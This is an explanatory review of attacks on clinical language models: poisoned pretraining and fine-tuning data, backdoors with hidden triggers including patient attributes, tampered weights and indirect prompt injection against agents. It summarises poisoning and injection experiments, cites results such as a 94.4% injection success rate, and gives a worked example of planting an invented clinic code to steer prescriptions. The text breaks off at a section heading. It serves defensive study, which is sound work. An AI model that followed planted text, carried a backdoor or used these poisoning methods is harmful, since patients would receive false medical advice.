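# Training-data poisoning and attacks on tool-using agents in clinical AI systems

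## Clinical language models and what prompt tests leave out

A clinical language model is a large language model used for clinical work, such as writing notes, supporting decisions or answering patients' questions. A large language model is a neural network that learns from a very large amount of text to predict what comes next in a passage. It writes answers by making these predictions one after another. What it learns is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Few hospitals build a model from scratch. They get one inside their electronic health record, rent access from a vendor, or download a free one and adapt it. Many people and organisations influence what the model learns and what it reads before a doctor or nurse sees its output.

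Testers usually check a model's security by typing hostile messages and reading the replies. These tests find real weaknesses, but they are poorly suited to finding attacks that enter through the training text, the weights file, a document the model looks up, or the result of an action it takes in a patient's record.

### From pretraining to the ward

*Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* (Goh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a discharge assistant as an example. Such an assistant drafts discharge instructions and prepares medication changes, and a clinician approves them before the medication list changes.

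The language model in a clinical AI system starts with pretraining. A developer, usually a company with no connection to the hospital, collects text, much of it from the public web, and trains the network to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). Anyone who can publish or edit a page that the developer will copy can alter what the model learns. Data poisoning means doing this deliberately to make the trained model behave as the attacker wants. Goh and colleagues cite an experiment in which false medical claims in just 0.001% of the training tokens made harmful output more likely.

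The next stage is fine-tuning, in which the developer trains the model further on a much smaller set of example requests with good answers. For a discharge assistant, those examples may well include a hospital's own past notes. The writers of the examples, the firm that sells them, the staff who export the notes and, in principle, anyone who writes in a chart can alter this set. The developer then trains the model on human feedback. Raters compare pairs of answers, a separate "reward model" learns to predict which answer they prefer, and further training pushes the language model towards answers with high predicted ratings. A dishonest rater or whoever stores the ratings can alter what the model learns at this stage.

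At any of these points, the attacker may try to cause a general error, such as false information about a drug, or to plant a backdoor, which is learned behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is in the input. The trigger can be a word, a phrase, an image feature or an attribute of the patient.

Different organisations often collect the data, train the model and build the application, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of the US standards agency NIST (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). Finished weights therefore pass between organisations. Privacy rules push health systems towards models that they can run on their own machines, according to Goh and colleagues, and many developers get these from public hosts such as Hugging Face. Someone uploads the weights, someone else may add an adapter (a small set of extra weights that fits the model to a task), and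 a vendor packages the result and later sends updates. Each of them can change the model directly without altering the training text. The model supply chain is everyone and everything a model passes through before use, from datasets and base weights to software packages, hosts and vendors.

In the hospital, the assistant works from whatever the surrounding software places in its input. This includes the system prompt, which contains standing instructions from the vendor or hospital. Retrieval adds documents looked up at the time of use, such as the anticoagulation policy and the last three clinic letters. Agent memory adds stored records of earlier interactions. The assistant may also run as an agent, meaning a language model that chooses and makes tool calls in a loop until a task is done. A tool call is a request for outside software to do something, such as open a chart or draft an order,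 and its result also goes into the input. The people who can alter what the model reads therefore now include the editor of the policy library, the clinic that wrote the letter, the patient who typed a message in the portal, and whoever runs the application that handles a tool call.

Vassilev and colleagues trace many of the weaknesses at this stage to the fact that data and instructions reach the model through the same channel, much as they did in SQL injection, a decades-old attack on databases. An attacker can therefore change what the model does by placing text the user never typed in material the model reads, a technique called indirect prompt injection.

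Vendors already sell most of these parts. TechTarget's *Epic's AI Charting goes live* reports that Epic, a leading maker of electronic health records, released a charting tool that drafts notes and recommends orders, and that at least seven healthcare organisations were using it at launch. In TechTarget's *Epic doubles down on AI growth with rapid capability expansion*, Epic's chief medical officer described another tool that reads a chest X-ray report, enters an incidental finding in the patient's record and schedules the follow-up appointment. The same article covers a platform where hospitals build custom agents and supply them with their own policies and knowledge bases. TechTarget's *Oracle Health upgrades AI agent with coding, charting features* describes an Oracle agent that summarises charts, suggests billing codes and creates orders, though clinicians still confirm the codes and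 sign the notes. In October 2026 Epic began to let its agents read from and act in other companies' applications, Landi (2026) reported in *Epic launches Connectors to link its AI tools with third-party apps*. A month later Deans (2026), in *Epic plans incoming and outgoing AI-agent connections for 2027*, listed who controls access among the matters that developers and policy specialists were debating.

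### What a prompt-based test does

In a prompt test, a tester writes a prompt, sends it to the model, and scores the reply. These tests differ mostly in the prompt. The scoping review *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, for example, sorts studies by whether the prompt was adversarial, misleading, or only varied in context. The best-known hostile prompt is the jailbreak, in which a user tries to get the model to ignore its safeguards.

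*A Practical Framework for Evaluating Medical AI Security* (Wang, Zhang and Yagemann, December 2025) proposes a simple test of this kind, designed so that any researcher can run it for free on an ordinary computer. It specifies four attacks, in which the user wraps a harmful request in an educational role-play, claims to be a senior clinician, escalates requests over several turns, or asks the model for identifying details from patient records. The records are synthetic, so the work doesn't need approval from an ethics board. Scenarios range from emergency medicine, toxicology and psychiatry, where a wrong answer can kill quickly, through oncology, paediatrics and cardiology, down to general practice. A scorer grades each reply from 1 (complete refusal) to 5 (complete compliance), and a 4 or 5 counts as a successful attack.

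The paper contains no results. Its target models are GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, and a compressed version with 82 million. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that neither has medical training. They also leave the number of scenarios to later pilot studies and concede that manual scoring is subjective. GPT-2 dates from 2019 and was never trained to refuse requests, so a scale that runs from refusal to compliance is of little use for scoring it. The privacy test is motivated by the concern that models memorise their training data, but GPT-2 never trained on these invented patients. Unless someone first trains it on them, which the protocol does not include, the test can only show whether the model repeats what is already in its input.

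Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025) ran a much stronger test in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, published in *JAMA Network Open* in the same month. They wrote 12 clinical scenarios, each a six-turn conversation between a patient and a model, and ran them on three small commercial models: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-2.0-flash-lite and Claude-3-haiku. In the attacked runs, code added hidden instructions to the patient's third message. Some used the patient's circumstances to nudge the model towards red ginseng or an opioid. Others supplied invented meta-analyses or guidelines in favour of plainly dangerous treatment, such as thalidomide in pregnancy. An attack counted as successful if the model made the unsafe recommendation at the fourth turn. They ran each scenario on each model three times with the attack and three times without it, for a total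 of 216 conversations.

The attack worked in 102 of 108 attacked conversations (94.4%), compared with 4 unsafe recommendations in 108 controls. It worked every time against GPT-4o-mini and Gemini-2.0-flash-lite, and in 30 of 36 conversations with Claude-3-haiku, which refused to recommend thalidomide in all three attempts. By the sixth turn, after the patient had asked about safety, the unsafe recommendation remained in 75 of the 108 attacked conversations.

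Lee and colleagues then tried the thalidomide case on three flagship models, this time using code in the patient's browser to insert hidden instructions before the first message. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro failed in all five runs, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet failed in four of five. With so few runs, five failures out of five are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 57% upwards, according to the Wilson interval, a common error range that Wang and colleagues recommend for such rates. The main result rests on more runs, but they cover only 12 clinical situations, with no clinician in the loop. The breakdown by severity seems unreliable, because five "extremely high" harm scenarios at nine runs each should give 45 attacked conversations, and the paper counts 36. The study does establish that these models, all from 2025 or earlier, readily followed planted text when the right answer was not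 in doubt.

### What the tests take for granted

Both designs assume that the model's weights have not been tampered with. Lee and colleagues even count an unsafe answer in a control run as a false positive, which makes sense only if the model can be trusted. More generally, Chang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on healthcare AI, found that researchers typically assume a provider of machine-learning services to be "honest-but-curious", meaning that it might look at the data but would leave the model intact. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, by contrast, treats both altered training and altered prompts as threats.

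Prompt tests can run for a long time without detecting that a model has been poisoned. Suppose a backdoor's trigger is a rare brand name that occurs in one prompt out of 10,000. A test with 1,000 ordinary prompts has roughly a 10% chance of including it, and a single strange answer would look like an ordinary mistake. Jailbreak tests can miss a planted falsehood that has no trigger, because they check whether the model refuses harmful requests, and a model that has learned a wrong dose will give it in reply to a harmless question. Standard medical benchmarks may not help either, since poisoned models score about as well on them as clean ones, as Goh and colleagues note. A vendor update can also replace the tested model with an untested one.

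In both tests, the attack also arrives through the prompt. Wang and colleagues treat the user as the attacker. Lee and colleagues make the attacker someone else and the patient the victim, which is an advance, but the hostile text is still inside the patient's own message. Neither test gives the model documents to retrieve or a memory to consult, so neither covers imported clinic letters, altered policy pages or poisoned memory entries. Lee and colleagues' results are indirect evidence about these cases, because a model that follows planted text in one place may follow it in another. But they don't show how often such attacks would succeed, because a planted document has to be retrieved before it can have any effect, and a developer may have trained the model to treat documents more cautiously than user messages.

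*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) classifies attacks by the time between planting and harm. An ordinary prompt injection takes effect immediately. With poisoned memory, the attacker's text enters in one session and takes effect in another, perhaps weeks later, so neither session alone contains evidence of both events. A test that consists of a single six-turn conversation ends before such an attack takes effect.

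Prompt tests also assume that the harm is a bad answer. Wang and colleagues grade the reply and Lee and colleagues grade the recommendation, which is reasonable for a chatbot. But an agent could open the wrong patient's chart, or queue an order that nobody asked for, and two steps later write a faultless discharge summary. A scorer who reads only the summary would miss the earlier error. The agent may even have had permission for each step, since, as Chu observes, authorised actions can cause harm in combination. A scorer who reads only the text can also overstate the harm, because an alarming reply does little damage if the software then blocks the order.

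### Four questions about an attacker

A threat model describes who the attacker is, what they can change, what they know and what they want. Chu characterizes attackers along four dimensions, which can be rephrased as questions about access, knowledge, goal and persistence.

The attacker with the least access is an outsider who can only leave content where the system will find it. A legitimate user with limited rights can do more, and someone upstream in the supply chain can do more still. Health care has possible attackers in each of these positions. Chang and colleagues mention patients who want a higher place on a surgical waiting list, clinicians who bill for needless treatment, insurers whose income depends on a prediction, and criminals who exploit old hospital systems. Their 2024 paper said that patients generally have no access to clinical AI systems, but Epic has since built an assistant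 that answers patients' questions from their own records.

An attacker's knowledge of the system ranges from "black-box", where they see only inputs and outputs, through "grey-box", where they know its design but not its weights, to "white-box", where they have full access to it. An adaptive attacker also knows the defences and adjusts to them, so a filter that stops every known attack may do much worse against an adaptive one.

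The attacker's goal may be to extract private data, change what the system does, or disable it. Vassilev and colleagues add misuse, where a user gets around the owner's restrictions, the aim of most jailbreaks. On persistence, Chu distinguishes a single attack from a sustained campaign. A hospital will also want to know how long whatever was planted survives and how to remove it.

Here are the answers for four attacks that a prompt test tends to miss:

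| Attack | Access: what can the attacker change? | Knowledge: what do they need to know? | Goal: what do they want? | Persistence: how long does it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training data | Web pages, datasets, clinical notes or ratings that a developer will train on | Roughly which sources the developer uses; not the weights | False claims in ordinary answers, or a backdoor | Until someone retrains or replaces the model; further training may not remove it |
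| Tampered model | Weights, an adapter or an update, somewhere in the supply chain | Usually the weights themselves | A backdoor or planted falsehood in a model that otherwise performs normally | Until the hospital installs a sound copy |
| Poisoned document or memory | A guideline, web page, imported note or stored record | Which questions will bring it up | Wrong advice, or an instruction that waits for a later session | Until someone deletes the entry, which may sit unused for weeks |
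| Hijacked tool call | Text that an agent reads during a task, such as a portal message or another application's reply | Which tools the agent has, and roughly how it uses them | An action, such as disclosing a chart or altering an order | Often a single task, though the change to the record remains |

The first two attacks can leave a hospital with the same faulty model, and papers often call both "poisoning". *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) separates them by who does the training. In data poisoning, the victim trains on bad data with an uncompromised procedure. In model poisoning, the attacker controls the procedure and hands over the finished model, so inspecting the hospital's own training data would not reveal the attack. The last two attacks often occur together, because a poisoned document is one way to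 hijack a tool call, but they need separate checks, one on what the system stores and one on what the agent does.

Chu goes further and offers a proof that a defence at one layer of an agent gives no protection against an attack at another. The conclusion follows almost by definition from the proof's assumptions that the layers share no content and that the defence inspects only its own layer. But real systems routinely pass text between layers. The practical advice still holds in a weaker form, which is that a hospital should find out what each of its checks examines.

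### Attack success rate and clean accuracy

Most of the experiments on these attacks report two numbers. Attack success rate is the share of attacked cases in which the attacker reaches the stated goal. In a slightly simplified version of Fendley and colleagues' notation,

ASR = (1/N) × Σ F(yᵢ, M(xᵢ)),

where N is the number of attacked cases, xᵢ is an input that carries the attack, yᵢ is the correct answer, M(xᵢ) is the model's output, and F is 1 if the attack succeeded and 0 if it failed. (Some studies let F take values in between, for example to grade how toxic a reply is.) Clean accuracy is accuracy on inputs that contain no attack. An attacker who wants to stay hidden needs the first number high and the second close to that of an untouched model.

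Suppose a hospital has a sound model and a suspect copy, and asks both the same 1,000 ordinary medication questions. The sound model answers 900 correctly (90.0% clean accuracy) and the copy 896 (89.6%), a difference well within chance. A tester who knows the trigger then adds it to 200 other questions. The copy recommends the attacker's drug in 184 of them, an attack success rate of 92%. The sound model recommends that drug in 6 of the same 200, a background rate of 3%. Someone who saw only the clean accuracy figures would have no reason to run the trigger test.

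Two other measures from Fendley and colleagues' review come up often. The poison rate is the share of training examples that the attacker altered, so 50 altered examples in a fine-tuning set of 10,000 give a poison rate of 0.5%. They define persistence as the attack success rate after someone has modified the model, for instance by training it further on clean data. If the copy's attack success rate fell from 92% to 60% after such training, its persistence would be 60%. Lee and colleagues instead use the word for a bad recommendation that is still there two turns later.

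Success rates from different studies are rarely comparable, because the studies differ in what they count as success and in which cases they include in the denominator. Suppose an attacker plants one document in a hospital's library and a tester asks 200 questions that it might affect. The search retrieves the document for 50 of them, and the model follows it in 40. That is 80% of the cases in which the model saw the document and 20% of all the questions, and a paper could fairly report either. The definition of success can matter as much. Lee and colleagues' 108 attacked conversations give a success rate of 94.4% if the unsafe recommendation must be present at the fourth turn, and 69.4% if it must be present at the sixth.

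## False medical claims planted in pretraining data

An attacker who wants a clinical language model to give wrong advice about vaccines can publish false articles and wait for a developer to train on them. The attacker doesn't need access to the model or to know which hospital will use it. Unlike a backdoor, a falsehood learned this way has no trigger, so any patient's question on the subject may bring it out. This means the attacker can't choose the victims, and a tester who happens to ask about the subject can find the falsehood without knowing a secret word.

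### From a web page to an answer

An attacker first publishes a false medical claim on a site that accepts text from strangers, such as a blog host, a forum or a preprint server. A crawler then copies the page. Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation, has collected web pages since 2007, and many developers build their training data from its archive. The archive keeps its copy, so a false page can stay in the training data after its host deletes it.

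Developers then filter the copies with software that typically removes duplicates, spam and badly written pages, and may favour pages that resemble trusted reference works. These filters mostly measure style and format rather than accuracy, so a false article with a methods section and a list of references may score better than an accurate but clumsy forum post. No developer can pay doctors to check billions of pages.

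Training adjusts the weights so that each passage becomes a little more likely. One false article has little effect, but thousands that make the same claim in different words all push the weights in the same direction. Suppose that a fraction q of the training passages follow a certain phrase with a false claim, and the rest follow it with the true one. If p is the probability that the model assigns to the false claim, training minimises the average loss

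L(p) = −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p),

which is lowest when p = q. A model that fitted its data perfectly would therefore produce the false claim as often as it had met it in that context. This means that the attacker's share of the text on one subject matters more than their share of the whole training set. A thousand false articles could outnumber everything else written about an obscure drug, yet hardly register among the articles on high blood pressure. (Real models depart from the formula, because they also generalise from similar passages.)

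According to *A practical risk framework for large language model use in life science* (2026), a model answers questions by following the probabilities it learned in training, not by retrieving verified facts. Unless the surrounding software adds a check, the model states a false claim as fluently as a true one.

### Which training text was open to outsiders

The 0.001% figure that Goh and colleagues cite comes from a simulated attack in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Alber et al., *Nature Medicine*, 2025). Alber and colleagues used The Pile, a public collection of 22 training datasets from 2020. To find out how much of it an outsider could poison, they considered what would happen if someone collected each dataset again today. They called a dataset vulnerable if strangers could add text to it without peer review, expert checks or similarly careful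 moderation.

Seven of The Pile's 22 datasets were vulnerable: Common Crawl, the web collection OpenWebText, GitHub, Stack Exchange, Hacker News, film subtitles, and YouTube subtitles. The other 15 were "stable", including the PubMed abstracts and the full-text articles in PubMed Central, which together supply most of The Pile's medical content. According to AMPLYFI's *Data poisoning*, a vendor blog article, 27.4% of the medical concepts the researchers found in The Pile were in the vulnerable datasets.

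Some of the classifications are debatable. Alber and colleagues counted Wikipedia as stable because its editors police it, but conceded that vandalism of a little-read article may go unnoticed and that a well-timed edit could end up in a data dump. They also counted arXiv as stable because moderators screen for offensive, unscientific and plagiarised papers, but a plausible false result could pass that screening. However, an attacker could only add pages to the kinds of source that supplied 27.4% of the medical text, not rewrite that text.

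### The poisoning experiments

Alber and colleagues used GPT-3.5-turbo, a commercial model, to write false articles in the style of medical research, averaging about 600 tokens each. They put none of these on the real web. The model's safeguards were easy to bypass. Alber and colleagues suspect that such safeguards depend too much on detecting alarming words, which a calm article in favour of the wrong operation does not contain.

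The researchers produced 5,000 articles for each attacked term, at a cost of less than $100 per 50,000 articles. They produced 150,000 in total within 24 hours, according to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*. The terms came from general medicine, medications and neurosurgery. Kowatek's *It’s remarkably easy to inject new medical misinformation into LLMs* reports 60 topics. Since 150,000 articles are enough for only 30 terms, the other 30 topics seem to have served as controls.

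The team then trained small GPT-style models from scratch. Seven of these had 1.3 billion parameters (weights) and were trained on 31.4 billion tokens each. One was a clean baseline. For the other six, the researchers replaced 0.5% or 1% of the training text with false articles, an average of 5,242 or 10,484 false tokens in every batch of about a million. If each model drew on the 50,000 articles for a single field, every article appeared in its training data roughly five times at the lower rate and ten times at the higher one.

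The team did not inject misinformation into GPT-4 or LLaMA 2, although a summary from NYU Langone Health, the lead author's institution, said it had. The team used GPT-4 to help with a screen for false statements, which the paper also proposes, and LLaMA 2 appears in a cost estimate.

To measure harm, the researchers gave each model the opening words of a sentence about a medical concept and let it write at least 30 more tokens. They varied the concept's name with synonyms from a large medical thesaurus. People then read hundreds of these passages and judged whether each was harmful. This method suits small models that can't hold a conversation, but completing a sentence is different from answering a patient. The openings also affect the result, since about half of those in the vaccine experiment concerned risks, dangers or side effects, which make alarming text more likely from any model.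 Because the clean and poisoned models received the same openings, the difference between their rates of harmful text is more informative than either rate alone.

Kowatek reports that models poisoned at rates of 0.5% and 1% were far more likely to produce misinformation on the attacked topics. They also produced more harmful content than the baseline on topics the attack did not target. Models that simply matched the frequencies in their training data would not be expected to do this. Perhaps they learned both the particular claims and a general habit of contradicting accepted medicine in the style of a research paper.

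Even half a percent would be a lot of text to plant, because the 60 topics averaged well over 200,000 mentions each. The researchers therefore tested lower rates, using models with 4 billion parameters trained on 104.7 billion tokens. They found a significant rise in harmful responses at rates as low as 0.001%.

### The vaccine example and its cost

Vaccine misinformation made up one million of the model's roughly 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001%. It came from about 2,000 articles, which cost $5 to generate, or a quarter of a cent each.

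The paper reports "a 4.8 percent increase in harmful content", in a passage quoted by Futurism. This almost certainly means a rise of 4.8 percentage points rather than 4.8% relative to the baseline. TechSpot reports that over 7% of the model's answers contained incorrect information at this dose. If both figures describe the same measure, a relative rise of 4.8% would be an increase from about 6.7% to 7%. An ordinary significance test would need more than 30,000 passages from each model to detect it, and the reviewers read hundreds. A rise of 4.8 points, from a little over 2% to a little over 7%, would be detectable with a hundred or so passages from each. On that reading, harmful output roughly tripled, with about 48 more harmful passages in every 1,000.

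Alber and colleagues then estimated what a similar attack would take against the 70-billion-parameter version of LLaMA 2, an open model from Meta:

| | Model in the experiment | Estimate for LLaMA 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 4 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | About 100 billion | 2 trillion |
| False tokens at 0.001% | 1 million | 20 million |
| False articles | 2,000 | 40,000 |
| Cost of generating them | $5 | Under $100 |
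| Rise in harmful output | About 4.8 percentage points | Not measured |

The training set is 20 times as large, so the estimate multiplies the number of articles by 20. This assumes that the attacker needs a constant proportion of the training data. The estimate may be too high, since experiments with hidden triggers, covered in the next section, found that a nearly constant number of documents was enough for models of different sizes. That finding may not hold for false medical claims planted without a trigger, because they compete with true statements on the subject, and a larger training set contains more true statements.

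The $5 also covers only writing the articles. The experiment put them straight into the training batches, so it skipped publication, crawling and filtering. If filters removed nine articles in ten, an attack at LLaMA 2's scale would require 400,000 articles, which would still cost under $1,000. Finding places to publish them all without attracting attention would probably be harder than paying for them.

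### Why medical benchmarks missed the change

The poisoned models performed about as well as the clean ones on standard tests. Alber and colleagues used five medical benchmarks. MedQA has 1,273 test questions from medical licensing exams, MedMCQA has 4,183 from Indian entrance exams, and PubMedQA has 500 about research abstracts. The other two are sections of MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, with 272 questions on clinical knowledge and 265 on professional medicine. Because models tend to favour answers in certain positions, the researchers averaged the results over every possible order of the choices. They also ran two general language tests.

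Much of the failure occurs because poisoning a narrow topic can have little effect on the total score. If 1% of the MedQA questions, or 13 questions, concern vaccines and poisoning spoils an extra 5% of the answers to them, the model's total would fall by less than one question. Chance alone can shift a score on a 272-question test by about five percentage points in either direction.

The score may also have held steady because a model with 1.3 billion parameters and this little training probably does not do much better than guessing on licensing questions, so misinformation could not lower its score much. The result is good evidence that a benchmark total is a poor detector of a narrow falsehood, but weaker evidence that a capable medical model could absorb a great deal of misinformation and keep its score.

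*Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* (2026) concludes from the study that benchmark performance cannot be the main indicator of safety. It recommends that developers and health systems also test for planted misinformation and compare outputs with biomedical knowledge bases.

### Small models, later training and an old dataset

The models were tiny by current standards, and it isn't clear whether larger models would be more or less vulnerable. Larger models tend to remember rare material better, so fewer exposures to a false claim might be enough. But they may also be better at recognizing what kind of source a passage came from, and learn that a certain style of article makes claims that the rest of medicine rejects. The experiment shows that the attack works at 4 billion parameters, but the LLaMA 2 estimate provides no evidence about whether it would cause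 harm at 70 billion.

A more serious limitation is that these models, unlike the ones hospitals buy, had not been trained to follow instructions or avoid harmful answers. Alber and colleagues did try three remedies, but none significantly reduced harmful output. They placed a request for safe, evidence-based output before each opening. They searched 23.5 million PubMed abstracts and added the closest match. They also fine-tuned a model with a 0.1% poison rate for ten passes over 16,407 medical questions and answers.

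The researchers acknowledge that these tests were rough. A model that only continues text may treat a request for safety as more text to continue, and it has not been trained to use a retrieved abstract. The retrieval test also returned only nine different abstracts. With samples this small, the tests could easily have missed a modest benefit. The researchers point to studies in which training on human feedback failed to eliminate hallucinations, the false statements that models make up. But such training may affect a claim learned from thousands of consistent articles differently from one the model made up.

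Carew, a physician who reviewed the study for the newsletter JournalFeed, considers its use of a single training dataset, The Pile, a significant limitation. The Pile is old, and developers have since changed how they collect and filter text. It is also unusually rich in PubMed articles. A newer dataset with better filters might contain fewer false articles, while one that drew more heavily on the open web would have less reviewed medical text to counter them. The 27.4% figure therefore can't be applied to another model. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications* still describes the training text of medical models in 2026 as large, varied and inconsistently vetted.

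According to the same paper, indirect prompt injection is often a more pressing risk than data poisoning for tools that retrieve documents or act as agents. This is a reasonable ranking for a hospital deciding what to fix first, since it controls its document library but not the data a developer crawled to train the model. To guard against poisoning, the hospital has to rely on testing the finished model.

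### Error, fraud and poisoning

A model can learn the same wrong dose from an attacker, a careless blogger or an old textbook, but only the attacker's text counts as data poisoning. *Generative AI and health misinformation* (2026) similarly distinguishes models that passively reproduce misleading content from models that someone has deliberately manipulated.

An outdated guideline was correct when it was published, and its writers did not intend to influence any model, so its presence in training data is not in itself poisoning. *Concerns of Using Large Language Models in Health Care Research and Practice* (2026) describes how a model whose training text ends at a certain date gives advice that conflicts with current guidelines. But if a drug company reposted a withdrawn guideline on hundreds of sites so that future models would keep recommending its product, that would be data poisoning,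 even though the guideline was once sound advice.

An honest error, such as a misplaced decimal point, isn't poisoning, however many sites copy it. A fraudulent trial is harder to classify because its author does intend to deceive. The intended victims are usually editors, regulators and doctors, and the model learns the false claims as a side effect. By the definition used here, the fraud counts as poisoning only if its author also meant to influence what models learn, so two identical papers could be classified differently.

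No filter can detect that intention from the text, and a wrong dose harms a patient just as much if the mistake was innocent. Tests of a model's answers should therefore check for falsehoods of any origin. Even the clean model in the vaccine experiment seems to have produced harmful text about 2% of the time. Intention matters more for predicting what happens next. Unlike a blogger who made a mistake, an attacker may publish a new version after a developer deletes the first, and will tend to pick subjects where they can make money or advance a cause.

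### Bixonimania, a planted disease

In early 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented an eyelid condition called bixonimania, supposedly caused by blue light from screens. They introduced it in a blog post in March, then posted two preprints about it, on 26 April and in early May. The lead author and his university were fictitious. The acknowledgements thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise, and one paper stated that it was made up.

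Chatbots nevertheless described bixonimania as real, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*. In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot called it intriguing and relatively rare, Google's Gemini attributed it to blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms matched it. A viral post later claimed that ChatGPT had diagnosed 40 million people with the disease, but aicentral traces that number to OpenAI's estimate of how many health questions ChatGPT receives in a day.

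Osmanovic Thunström told Scientific American that she designed the hoax to show how text travels through Common Crawl into a model (*This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*). She also said that chatbots take in live information from the internet. If a chatbot found the blog post through a search, the case is an example of a poisoned document rather than poisoned training data.

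The dates of the earliest answers suggest that they came from live search rather than pretraining. To Vima's *Πάσχετε από bixonimania* (2026) dates Copilot's answer to 13 April 2024, about four weeks after the blog post and 13 days before the first preprint. Developers normally need months to collect text, train a model and release it. Copilot and Gemini, then called Bing and Bard, had been able to use the internet since at least August 2023, as The Scholarly Kitchen's *Was ChatGPT set up to fail* (2023) noted. *Concerns of Using Large Language Models* gives training cut-offs of September 2021 for ChatGPT version 3.5 and April 2023 for version 4. The word "bixonimania" first appeared in March 2024, so neither version could have learned it in pretraining.

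The models may have made up some answers without any source. Users sometimes named the disease in their question, and a model may generate an answer about a name that was not in its training data. It could call an unfamiliar condition "relatively rare" just by guessing. The link to blue light is harder to guess from the name alone, though some users had mentioned blue light themselves.

The later answers are harder to explain because models released in 2025 could have been trained on the hoax, found it by searching, or both. Chatbots with a search tool do not always use it, and Columbia Journalism Review's *AI chatbots can search the web, so why don’t they* found their decisions about when to search inconsistent. Osmanovic Thunström recalls that when she described only the symptoms, chatbots first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies, then suggested bixonimania after she had ruled these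 out and mentioned long hours at a screen.

By spring 2026 the answers had mostly changed. Perplexity, which advertises that it takes its content from the web in real time, still described bixonimania as an emerging disease. But when a reporter for Straight Arrow News' *The truth behind a medical condition that never existed* asked Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT about sore eyes and dark circles, none mentioned bixonimania, and all three rejected it when asked about it by name. Google attributed the earlier errors to older models, according to Qazinform's *Scientists invent fake illness and AI spreads it as real*. That doesn't settle the matter either, because by then any search would have turned up news of the hoax.

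A tester could get clearer evidence by turning search off and comparing two versions of a model, one with a training cut-off before March 2024 and one with a later cut-off. The tester would describe the symptoms in many new conversations without naming the disease. If only the later version suggested bixonimania, training would be the likely source. Without such a comparison, the case shows that planted medical text can reach patients through chatbots, but not whether any model learned it in pretraining.

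The hoax also fooled human readers. A paper in *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed journal, cited one of the preprints as genuine research, and the journal retracted the paper in March 2026. PubMed Central, which Alber and colleagues had classed as stable, carries articles from *Cureus*. A false claim that starts on an open site can enter a reviewed source when an author cites it without reading it. Even a training set limited to reviewed articles could have included the false claim about bixonimania this way, unless the developer removed the retracted paper first.

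## Poisoned fine-tuning, hidden triggers and the number of samples needed

Unlike a falsehood planted without a trigger, a backdoor lets the attacker choose the victims. Planting one may also take surprisingly few training examples, and several papers conclude from this that hospitals are vulnerable no matter how much clean data their models are trained on.

### What a backdoor is

*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) defines a backdoor through the training data. The clean data are pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ) of an input and a good answer. The attacker adds a trigger t to some other inputs and pairs each of them with an answer of their own choosing:

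D_poison = {(g(xⱼ, t), yⱼ*)},

where g(x, t) is the input x with the trigger applied and y* is the attacker's answer. The developer then trains on the clean and poisoned pairs together. The attack has worked if the trained model f meets two conditions:

f(x) ≈ y when the trigger is absent, and f(g(x, t)) ≈ y* when it is present.

For example, an attacker might take 200 notes from a fine-tuning set, add an invented clinic code to each, and change the recommended treatment to their own drug. The trained model would recommend that drug whenever a note contained the code and make correct recommendations for all other notes.

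Untriggered poisoning has no trigger t, so g(x, t) is just x. The poisoned examples give bad answers to the same sort of ordinary questions that the clean examples answer well, so the two sets train the model in opposite directions. A trigger such as a made-up clinic code never appears in the clean data, so no clean example counteracts the attack. This difference strongly affects how many samples an attack needs.

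Bias comes from the clean pairs. If doctors gave one group of patients less pain relief, the "good" answers in their notes differ by group, and the model learns that difference even though nobody intended it. Deleting D_poison would remove a backdoor but not the bias.

### When the trigger is a patient's own attribute

An attacker can use a patient's age, sex, race or language as the trigger, which avoids having to add a code to anyone's chart because the trigger is already present. The trigger doesn't have to be stated explicitly. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) point out in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that a backdoor could respond to the way members of a social group write.

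In *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026) imagine a radiology model that misses early lung cancers in certain groups because an insider planted about 250 images in its training data. The errors resemble known health disparities, so nobody investigates for years.

Even models that nobody has tampered with change their answers when the patient's demographic details change. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) collects several earlier audits. In one, adding a demographic description changed 20.3% of answers to medical exam questions across six models. In audits of emergency triage, swapping the patient's gender changed between 9.9% and 43.8% of answers from five commercial models. The same paper notes that auditors rarely compare such figures with the share of answers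 that change when the identical question is repeated.

Suppose an auditor gives a model 1,000 cases twice, changing only the patient's sex, and 150 answers change. If 120 answers change when the auditor repeats the same cases unchanged, most of the 150 changes are probably noise. The direction of the changes is more informative, because noise should move about as many answers towards stronger pain relief as away from it. If women get less relief than men in 100 of the changed cases and more in 50, the model is probably treating women and men differently.

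That still doesn't show whether the cause is past prescribing or an attacker. If the model showed no such difference before fine-tuning, the fine-tuning data are the likely source. If most of the responsible examples came from one account, an attack becomes more plausible, but the account might belong to a doctor who is prejudiced and not an attacker. An attacker who uses a common attribute can hide the cause of the harm quite well, but any audit that varies the attribute has a good chance of finding the harm itself.

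### Two early clinical experiments

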